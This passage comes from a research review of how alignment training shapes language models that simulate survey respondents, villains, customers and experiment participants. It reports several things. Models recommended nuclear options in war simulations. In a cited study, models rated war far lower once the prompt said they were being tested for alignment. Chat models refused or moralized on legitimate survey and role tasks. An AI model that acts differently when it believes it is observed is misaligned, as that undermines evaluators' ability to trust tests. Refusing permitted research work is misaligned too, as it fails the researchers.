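$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\%$$

of games. The rest of the gap up to 95% could come from facing an opponent who escalates too, from playing a leader instead of advising one, or from the newer versions of some models.

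Safety training produced neither frequent refusals nor consistent restraint in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Refusals and unusable answers together made up less than 0.5% of any model's responses. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Human experts might also disagree with one another and treat the two countries differently, but Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and they name an expert baseline as future work.

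### One sentence about alignment

Models' restraint can depend on whether the prompt resembles a safety test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts covered $2^5 = 32$ scenarios, with the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims, and economic cost each described as either low or high. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

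That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to 0.06, so it rated promising and hopeless wars almost the same. The chance of success had the largest influence on ratings in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence in 12 of them once it was added. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found that this shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and that the weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

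The language of the prompt can matter too. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

A simulated leader who hardly responds to the chance of winning is safer than one who does, but probably less like a real leader. Chupilkin did not test the 32 scenarios on people, so it is unknown whether 20.7 or 7.3 is closer to the human average.

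## Refusals and moral commentary in simulated surveys

Chat models often refuse to say, in the role of a survey respondent, that they dislike a group of people, although models almost never refused to plan for war in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Social scientists need such answers because they study prejudice and hostility. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in base and aligned versions of six open models. These were two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

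The researchers want simulated respondents to have algorithmic fidelity, which means that ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds are related in a model's output as they are in real groups. A model that gave Democrats and Republicans identical views could match the national average but would have little fidelity. The team that introduced silicon samples, four of whom also worked on this study, proposed four tests. The text should read as if a person wrote it, fit the persona in the prompt, and answer the question sensibly. The answers of many simulated people should also vary as real answers do.

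### Opinions about other groups

In Study 1, each prompt described a persona in the first person, stated whether the persona liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, and ended just before the persona's opinion. The persona might be a gay person who dislikes straight people, or a Muslim who likes atheists. Other prompts concerned gender, race, political party and, as a harmless control, favourite colour. Each model received 450 prompts.

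GPT-4o coded the answers with seven yes-or-no questions. It counted a refusal when the model explicitly declined, moralizing when the answer explained that the persona's belief might violate moral values, and assistant commentary when the text revealed that an AI assistant had written it. On a sample of 450 answers, adding GPT-4o to three human coders lowered their agreement only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

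Base models received only the unfinished text. Aligned models received it in three ways: alone, with a request to complete the sentence, and with a request to do so "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant".

Base models refused 2% of the time, and aligned models up to ten times as often. Given the same unfinished text, aligned models moralized in about 40% of answers and base models in about 1%. One aligned model praised a persona for liking Asian people and then warned about stereotypes. Up to two-thirds of aligned models' answers contained assistant commentary, compared with less than 1% of base models' answers. The strictest instruction not to comment cut this share to almost a quarter, but models refused more often when the prompt contained instructions. Lyman and colleagues suspect that models told not to comment refuse instead.

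Giving a chat model only the unfinished text is a harsh test, because the text looks like a message from a user who has just confessed to disliking someone, and nothing in it asks the model to play that user. The 40% figure is therefore partly a result of the prompt's format. Lyman and colleagues compared content using the strictest instruction, which is fairer.

Even then, base models were 13 percentage points more likely than aligned models to give an opinion. Their answers agreed with the attitude in the prompt nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for aligned models. A third of the prompts described dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with only 9% of the aligned models' answers. The gap was widest for personas who disliked the group and much smaller for those who liked it.

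Safety training probably can't fully explain why aligned and base models differ in how often they give an opinion. Some of the largest gaps concerned people who like a certain colour, which is a harmless topic, while questions about political parties showed almost no gap. Aligned models don't avoid opinions in general, either. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, aligned models gave an opinion slightly more often than base models did. Post-training may have taught aligned models not to judge people by a group label, even a trivial one, but that doesn't explain the result for parties.

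### Four words for each party

Study 2, unlike Study 1, had human answers for comparison. They came from an earlier survey in which 1,322 Americans each wrote four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Previous silicon-sampling work had found that an early GPT-3 produced similar lists. Lyman and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 12 models, giving each model every respondent's ideology, party, social class, age and gender. GPT-4o then coded whether each list mentioned personal traits, policies or social groups, and whether it was positive, negative or extreme.

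Refusals fell below 0.1% for both base and aligned models. The prompt for aligned models told them to respond with only four words, which left little room for moral commentary. Post-training affected the choice of words instead. Aligned models' lists were more positive, less negative and less extreme than base models', and they mentioned social groups less often.

After post-training, the models mentioned social groups less often, which brought them closer to the human answers, but the extremity of their answers moved further away. Their tone went from too negative to too positive. People also used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, but it was much smaller in the aligned models. A researcher studying whether Americans judge one party more harshly could therefore get a misleading answer even from a complete, neatly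 formatted dataset.

Aligned models were better at staying in character. GPT-4o could guess the writer's party more easily from the aligned models' lists, and its success rate was closer to the rate for human lists in every model family except Llama 3 8B.

Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor aligned models are better for every purpose. They recommend that researchers first run a small test of whether a model can do the task at all, then compare its answers with a human sample. That advice seems right, especially since neither type matched the human lists closely. However, part of the difference between the two types may come from the prompts, because base models received a first-person description to continue, while aligned models received a second-person description with an extra instruction.

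### What base models get wrong

Base models rarely refuse, but they often fail in other ways. In Study 2, five of the six base models wrote four words and kept going. Mistral 7B added sentences about the respondent's background, Llama 3 8B repeated such sentences until it ran out of space, and Llama 3 70B usually went on to describe the other party. The sixth, Gemma 2 9B, nearly always stopped after one word. Its aligned version was only somewhat better, so Lyman and colleagues excluded both. For the other models, they kept only the first four words. Cutting the extra text works for a short list but would be much harder for an interview or a long argument.

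Base models are trained to predict text, so they tend to continue a prompt instead of following its instructions. Their answers also don't always fit the persona. In Study 1, about one in five did not match the attitude the prompt had just stated.

Base models also write offensive text. Some of it is what the researcher asked for, because real people hold prejudiced views. But the base models described the parties more negatively than people did, so their output can exaggerate people's hostility, just as aligned models' output can hide it.

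### Missing answers and wrong answers

Researchers can count how often a model refuses to answer, but they can't easily tell when training has softened an answer, because it looks like any other.

Missing answers distort survey results most when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a researcher simulates 500 liberals and 500 conservatives and asks whether they support sharp cuts to immigration. An accurate model would have 20% of the liberals and 80% of the conservatives say yes, or 50% overall. But the researcher's model refuses to write half of the conservatives' supportive answers.

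| Simulated group | Would say yes | Would say no | Refusals | Recorded yes | Recorded no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 liberals | 100 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 conservatives | 400 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

If she drops the refusals, she finds 300 supporters among 800 answers:

$$\frac{100+200}{800} = 37.5\%$$

She could instead impute the missing answers, which means filling them in from the answers she has. Two-thirds of the conservatives who answered said yes, so she would count about 133 of the 200 missing answers as yes:

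$$\frac{300+133}{1000} \approx 43\%$$

Imputing by party still gives an estimate below the true 50%, because the conservatives who answered differ from those who did not. It would have recovered the true figure if the model had refused conservatives at random. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes this pattern as typical of real surveys too.

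She can't tell from the recorded answers which kind of refusal she is dealing with. Without further assumptions, she can only calculate bounds on support. It is 30% if all 200 missing answers were no and 50% if all were yes.

Using a language model to fill in refused answers does not solve the problem. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's accuracy at predicting answers is a poor guide to whether its imputed answers give valid estimates. Replacing refusals with the model's average answer, as Ouyang and colleagues did in their survey of risk-taking, also hides variation. A dependable correction needs some human answers because, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out, prompt engineering and fine-tuning lack formal statistical guarantees.

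Now suppose the model answers "no" in those 200 cases instead of refusing. The researcher has 1,000 answers and an estimate of 30%, which is further from the truth than any of the estimates above. With no answers missing, she has no reason to calculate bounds. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) reports both kinds of failure. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused a question about reducing the number of polling stations in Democratic-leaning areas. In other cases, models answered but ignored the persona's backstory and used their default moral reasoning.

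Human respondents also skip questions, but less often. In the European survey used by *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), 14.9% of people did not place themselves on a left–right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. These were the two value-laden questions that people skipped most. At least one of the models refused them completely, and the main analysis left them out. Dropping such questions restricts the comparison to less sensitive subjects, on which models and people may agree more.

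### Refusals that depend on the persona

Models often refuse some personas more than others, which makes refusals harder to handle. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had five models complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma for 627 personas, three times each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 8% to 10% of personas in each run, and 107 personas at least once. It did so for 61% of those who had not finished high school but 4% of those with some college education, and for 43% of the very religious but 8% of the somewhat religious. It also refused 60% of personas aged 15 to 18, sometimes explaining that the prompt involved a minor. The refusals therefore removed many of the personas whose answers would matter most in a study of stigma.

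The model refused in all three runs for only 17 personas. Sharma and colleagues dropped these and averaged the available answers for the rest. This keeps the sample nearly complete, but it would not remove the bias if the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have expressed strong stigma. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4, never refused.

Even trivial details about a user can affect how often a model refuses. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused political requests 7 to 10 percentage points more often when users said they supported the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, than when they said they supported the Philadelphia Eagles.

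However, refusals usually depend more on the model and the task than on the persona. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open chat models how 15 kinds of people would label texts, for example as offensive or not. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, then the persona, then the wording of the prompt. Averaged over tasks and models, refusal rates ranged from about 4% for an able-bodied person to 15% for a Black person, with a White person at 12%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas because it tested few models and tasks.

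### Newer models

Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the prompts about offensive language in that study, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Among Google's Gemma models, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for the later Gemma 2 9B. Newer models therefore do not always refuse less often than older ones.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, provide more recent figures. They gave models a short first-person biography followed by a question from a national election survey. The biography described the user, and the prompt did not ask the model to play that person, but many persona prompts look much the same. Most open models refused less than 1% of the time. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of prompts, and three other models refused conservatives clearly more often than liberals:

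| Model | All biographies | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 13.5% |

Refusal rates varied even more by subject for Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 72% of questions about abortion but only 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine.

Counting only explicit refusals can badly understate the missing data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused only 5.4% of prompts, but it still gave no usable rating for 41% of them after up to five retries. It mostly wrote overviews of the issue without choosing an answer. Ratings were also missing more often for conservatives (47%) than for liberals (37%). Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded the model from this part of their analysis.

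Retrying recovers some answers, but they may differ from those a model gives on the first try. The average difference between Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberals and to conservatives was 0.62 points on a five-point scale, but 0.47 among the answers recovered by retrying. About 12% of the prompts never produced an answer. Depending on what those answers would have been, the difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15, so the missing answers could reverse the result. A reversal is unlikely, since counting every missing answer as neutral gives a difference of 0.55.

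The form of the prompt also affects whether a model answers. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 30% of conversations that asked directly for its opinion, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8%. When the user argued a position instead of asking, refusals fell to 1% or less. But an argument can sway the answer, so arguing a position is a poor way to collect unbiased survey data.

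Models sometimes refuse because of the persona rather than the question. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) told eight models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, then asked them harmless survey questions, such as whether the world is a pretty safe place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the role in all 173 recorded attempts, but completed the same survey as an ordinary tax accountant. The other seven models accepted the role and answered.

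## Simulating selfish, deceitful and hostile people

A model that accepts a dishonest role still has to play it convincingly. This matters in economic simulations because people often behave well for fear that others will cheat or punish them. In the ultimatum game, people reject \$10 out of \$100 so often that a proposer who offers it earns only about \$9 on average, while one who offers an even split earns close to \$50. If simulated responders accept every offer, offering \$10 earns \$90 and becomes the better strategy. Similarly, inspections would look useless in a simulated market without lying sellers, as would fraud checks in a simulated payment system without thieves.

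### Egoists and villains from fiction

The most direct test is Moral RolePlay, a benchmark from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains who set out to do harm. The researchers told the model that it was "an expert actor", described the character and the scene, and had it continue the story.

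Other language models rated the results. They listed every point at which the character's words, thoughts or actions did not fit the description, and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to slip. A character with two lapses, of severity 3 and 2, over six turns would score $5 - 2.5 - 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1$.

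The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline is between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains score only slightly lower. This is a bigger problem for economic simulation than a drop only for villains would be, because markets contain far more egoists than villains.

The gap is fairly small, however. Each point of severity lowers the score by 0.5, so a fall of 0.43 is less than one extra point of severity per character. Egoists' scores would also fall by about that much if they spoke three fewer turns, with no additional lapses.

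Of the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the largest penalties. Models often had villains shout instead of scheme. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two trade insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits.

Reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Across seven models that can work with or without it, the average score for villains was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without. Three models did better with reasoning and four did worse.

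### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety alignment because the traits that models portray worst conflict with what developers train models to be. But they tested no base models, so they can't show that the problem starts with post-training. They also used language models as raters, which may be poor judges of how a villain would behave.

Some of the paper's results fit the explanation badly. Loyalty poses no threat to safety, yet loyal paragons drew a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains did (3.33). Safety training discourages violence at least as directly as it discourages hypocrisy, but one of the easiest villains to play was Francis Begbie, the violent, impulsive character from *Trainspotting*. Deceit may simply be harder to write. A deceitful character says one thing while planning another, so the writer has to keep track of both, whereas a violent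 character can say what he means.

The ranking of models is also weak evidence. Yi and colleagues point out that Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, did poorly as villains, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 tenth and Claude Opus 4.1 sixteenth out of 18. But Grok 4 came thirteenth, DeepSeek-V3 seventeenth and Qwen3-Max last. Because some models are worse at playing any role, a fairer measure is how far each model's score drops from paragons to villains. Claude does not stand out by this measure. Without reasoning, the drop was 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast, 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

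Lack of practice does not explain these results any better. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection behind the benchmark, so models may have had less practice with them. But egoists make up 27.5%, slightly more than paragons, and models still play them much worse.

In a controlled experiment, *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on role-play dialogue in which the share of villains ranged from none to half. As the share rose, role-playing improved and safety scores fell. Role-playing and safety therefore seem to compete, but the experiment shows only that training on villain roles weakens safety. It does not quite show that safety training makes a model worse at playing villains.

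*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) amplified internal features of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct associated with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The model became more exploitative but not more deceptive. The researchers suggest that alignment training may have targeted deception especially. Repeating the experiment on the base model would help test this.

Chat models can give selfish answers one at a time. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played toxic characters and gave low scores to care and fairness on a moral questionnaire. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) adjusted a model's personality traits, and its gifts in the dictator game changed as they do in human studies. Models may fail when they have to make a consistent series of selfish choices, as in negotiation or fraud.

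### Chatrooms without quarrels

People show social desirability bias when they give answers that make them look good. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models show a similar bias when they simulate groups. They had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families run chatrooms in which each participant had a social role and spoke in turn. They compared these conversations with two collections of conversations between crowd workers.

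The simulated conversations were more repetitive from one message to the next and more positive in tone than the human ones, stuck more closely to the first topic, and contained fewer words of disagreement. The participants the models invented were also unusually privileged. Depending on the model, 27% to 62% were professionals, compared with 10% of the world's workers. At most 6% were farm workers or labourers in elementary jobs, compared with 40% worldwide.

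When Bian and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate groups of up to 32 participants, the tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five. Each participant responds to messages that are already agreeable, which may make its own replies even more polite.

Post-training is a plausible source of the cheerfulness. In two public datasets for preference training, the replies that raters preferred were more positive than those they rejected, though Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The pattern in the invented occupations probably arises before post-training, because professionals also account for 52% of occupation mentions in a large collection of books. Not all chat models are equally cheerful. The reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly in tone from one of the two human collections.

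The human conversations were a limited benchmark. The crowd workers chatted in pairs, so nobody knows how the tone would change in a human group of 32. Neither they nor the simulated participants had anything to fight over. People in a real dispute are probably less polite than paid strangers making conversation, so the gap between people and simulations could be larger there.

### Over-polite customers

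Records of real customers confirm that suspicion. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark that follows 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform, for three months. Models are given a user's history and predict what the user does or writes next. In customer-service conversations, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The simulated customers favoured phrases such as "Could you" and "May I ask". The real customers wrote about refunds, fakes and broken goods, and told staff to hurry up. The researchers had removed hate speech and violent content from the data, so even the human data leaves out the most hostile customers.

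Overly polite simulated customers can make a service look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 models played customers of the same AI agent, which handled airline bookings and shop orders. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers also volunteered more information, so politeness alone does not explain the difference.

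In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users led to overestimates of agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimates on the hardest ones.

None of these customer studies compared base models with their aligned versions, but research on social media has. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine open models to reply to posts as particular users would. A classifier distinguished base models' replies from real ones less accurately than it did instruction-tuned models' replies, but it was still right at least 85% of the time for every model. Toxicity was one of the most useful features for telling them apart. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base versions of Llama and Mistral readily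 mirror a hostile prompt, while the instruction-tuned versions do so much less. Post-training therefore seems to suppress hostility, but neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training.

Giving a model examples of a person's writing can bring the hostility back, but it may also turn the simulated person into a caricature. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo et al., 2025) simulated 1,186 people who had posted about the 2024 American election. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Chat models given only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies, but when they were also given 30 of the user's own posts, Google's models exceeded the human rate. They also exaggerated users' partisanship.

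### Customers who never walk away

A firm cares more about whether a customer leaves than about her tone. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied this with an unusually good dataset of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their children, 793 of which ended with the parent paying. Chen gave a model the start of a real conversation and asked it to write the parent's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

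Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Real and simulated parents differed most after a sales pitch, when 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the offer. A firm that tested its sales methods on these simulated parents would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

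Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient changed its average error from 0.24 of a stage too keen to 0.04 too reluctant. But the model now made eventual buyers too reluctant, and it still made non-buyers slightly too keen. Chen treats this as a failure to learn who should walk away, but some of the error is unavoidable because the model did not know who would buy. Even a perfect forecaster with the same information would, on average, make future non-buyers look too keen and future buyers too reluctant. The model's excessive average keenness before the instruction is better evidence of distortion.

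An invented example shows how such an error can reverse a decision. A firm pays a \$40 refund for each justified complaint and wonders whether to offer only an apology. A share $r$ of customers would retaliate by taking their business elsewhere, which costs the firm \$200 each in future profit. The others would accept the apology at no cost. An apology therefore costs $200r$ dollars on average and is cheaper than a refund only if $r$ is below 20%.

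Suppose that retaliation happens as often as resistance did among Chen's non-buyers, in reality and in simulation. (Resisting a sales pitch is not the same as retaliating, so the rates are only for illustration.)

$$\text{real customers: } 0.251 \times 200 = \$50.20$$
$$\text{simulated customers: } 0.135 \times 200 = \$27.00$$

The simulation predicts that apologies will save the firm \$13 per complaint, but the firm actually loses \$10.20 per complaint. Simulating more customers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

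If the simulated customers never retaliated, apologies would appear to cost nothing, and the simulation would lead the firm to choose them even if each lost customer cost it \$10,000. The opposite error is also possible. GPT-4 never forgave a single defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and simulated customers that unforgiving would lead the firm to pay refunds when an apology would have been enough.

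## Two large benchmarks with opposite overall results

Post-training may help a model predict people on some tasks and hurt it on others, so a study of one game or one survey can mislead. Two teams that pooled data from many experiments and surveys got opposite overall results. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people in every domain they examined. Hu and colleagues found that the best simulators are all instruction-tuned, and that instruction tuning improves large models.

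The results conflict even for a single model. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B came closest to human behaviour of all the models Binz and colleagues tested. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, it scored less than half as much as its instruction-tuned version.

### Predicting the next response in an experiment

In May 2026, Binz and colleagues released Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one participant's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what she saw and what she answered. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press E for a real word or R for an invented one. The participant in the published example pressed R for "seaplane", and a good model of people should assign some probability to that mistake.

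Binz and colleagues score a model using the probability $p$ it gives to each response the participant actually made, given the transcript up to that point. The score for each response is its negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, so a lower average is better. A response given a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one given 5% scores 3.00. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the best average, 1.557, which is what a model would get by giving each actual response a probability of $e^{-1.557}$, or about 21%. This is a better result than it may seem, because some tasks have far more than two possible responses.

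In the main comparison, base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families almost always did better than their post-trained counterparts. All the models received plain text. The instruction-tuned models did even worse when Binz and colleagues used the usual chat format, so plain text does not seem to have put them at a disadvantage.

By contrast, the earlier *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) concluded that RLHF plays a crucial role in bringing models closer to human behaviour. Three of its four authors also worked on Psych-201.

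### How large the loss is

Binz and colleagues report the loss as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual values:

$$d = \frac{\text{average cost after post-training} - \text{average cost of base model}}{\text{standard deviation of the costs}}$$

They calculate $d$ for each experiment and average over experiments. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Every average for post-training is below 0.2. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a chart of the averages by domain.

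The last column converts $d$ into the probability that a cost drawn at random from the base model is lower than one drawn at random from the other model. If the models did not differ, this would be 50%. The conversion assumes that both models' costs are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Loss from post-training | Average $d$ | Base model's cost is lower |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 | 53% |
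| Reasoning models | 0.14 | 54% |
| Vision models | 0.07 | 52% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Economic games | 0.06 | 52% |
| Reasoning tasks | 0.12 | 53% |
| Psycholinguistics (experiments on language) | 0.18 | 55% |

Even when $d$ is small, post-training may have made predictions worse for every participant. For example, if some participants are much more predictable than others, their average log losses might have a standard deviation of 0.30. If post-training adds 0.03 to each participant's average, $d$ is only 0.1, although the base model predicts every participant better. A response that had a probability of 50% before post-training would then have a probability of about 48.5%. An effect like this would explain how base models can win nearly every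 comparison by small margins. It would matter little for a rough forecast, but more for a long simulation in which errors add up.

The figure for economic games is the lowest of the three domains in the table. Shapira and colleagues found much larger gaps in bargaining. The two studies use different measures, but bargaining may also be harder for aligned models than most economic games are.

The gap between base and aligned models widened about eightfold from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues found that the base models improved with each generation, so an aligned model could predict people better than its predecessor did and still fall further behind its base model. They report this trend only for the Qwen family.

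They suggest that post-training replaces human error with correct answers. This would fit the losses on reasoning tasks, but it fits the vision models less well, because learning to process images has no obvious connection with rational choice. Any further training unrelated to human behaviour might cause some of the loss. But further training is not harmful in itself, since the Centaur model, which was trained on psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model even on new tasks.

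### Descriptions of the participant add almost nothing

Binz and colleagues also tested persona prompts. They placed a short mock interview before the transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where they had this information. If personas help a model imitate individuals, the model should have predicted that person's responses better with the description than without it.

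It hardly changed the cost. The benefit ranged from $d = -0.02$, a slight loss, for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct to $d = 0.02$ for the base version of Llama3.1-70B. The result was the same in experiments on development, where people of different ages are known to behave differently. (Instruction tuning cost the Qwen2 models only 0.02, so by the same standard it had almost no effect on that generation.)

A participant's earlier responses may reveal more about her than her age and nationality do. Huang and colleagues measured something close to this with a personality questionnaire. GPT 5.6 Sol correctly predicted 32.4% of answers from a person's demographic details, 43.1% from her answers to the preceding questions and 48.0% from her answers to all the other questions. A Psych-201 transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, so a description adds less. It might still help with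 the first few responses of a session, but an average over the whole session would hide that.

Many simulations have no earlier responses to draw on, and they are often meant to produce a realistic population rather than an accurate forecast for each person. The Psych-201 result does not rule out a benefit in such simulations, but it does mean that researchers cannot assume a persona prompt will make a model respond like a particular person.

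### Predicting how a group divides

Each prompt in SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, describes a group, such as American crowd workers, and includes one multiple-choice question. The model predicts what share of the group chose each answer. The questions come from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, the newest from April 2025.

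The score compares the model with a guess that gives every option an equal share. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the uniform guess, then

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD is total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose that people divide 70/30 between two options and the model predicts 95/5. The model is off by 0.25 and the uniform guess by only 0.20, so

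$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{0.25}{0.20}\right) = -25$$

The model has picked the right majority and still done worse than a guess based on no knowledge at all.

This formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance between people and the uniform guess across a whole dataset. That average is 0.335 over the benchmark's main set of questions, which would give the same 95/5 prediction a score of about +25. A model can therefore score above zero on a question without beating a uniform guess on it, although a positive average over a whole dataset does show that the model beat a uniform guess on that dataset.

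Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

Instruction tuning helped large models and hurt small ones. The table shows the largest pair and a small pair from each family.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
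| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |

The full results contain 13 such pairs. The tuned version scores higher in all six pairs with at least 14 billion parameters, while the base version scores higher in six of the seven smaller ones. The average gain from tuning is about 1.5 points, so a benchmark with more small models could easily have shown an average loss.

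Small models may struggle to state sensible percentages, which is a separate skill. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. This seems natural, since estimating the share of Slovak women who hold some view depends partly on factual knowledge.

Extra reasoning helped little, if at all. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a budget for reasoning before it answered lowered its score from 40.80 to 39.46, while increasing o4-mini's reasoning effort raised its score from 27.77 to 28.99. This is consistent with the results on Psych-201, where reasoning models had the largest average loss of the three kinds of post-trained model.

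Five leading models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when the prompt asked about a particular group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### Where people agree and where they differ

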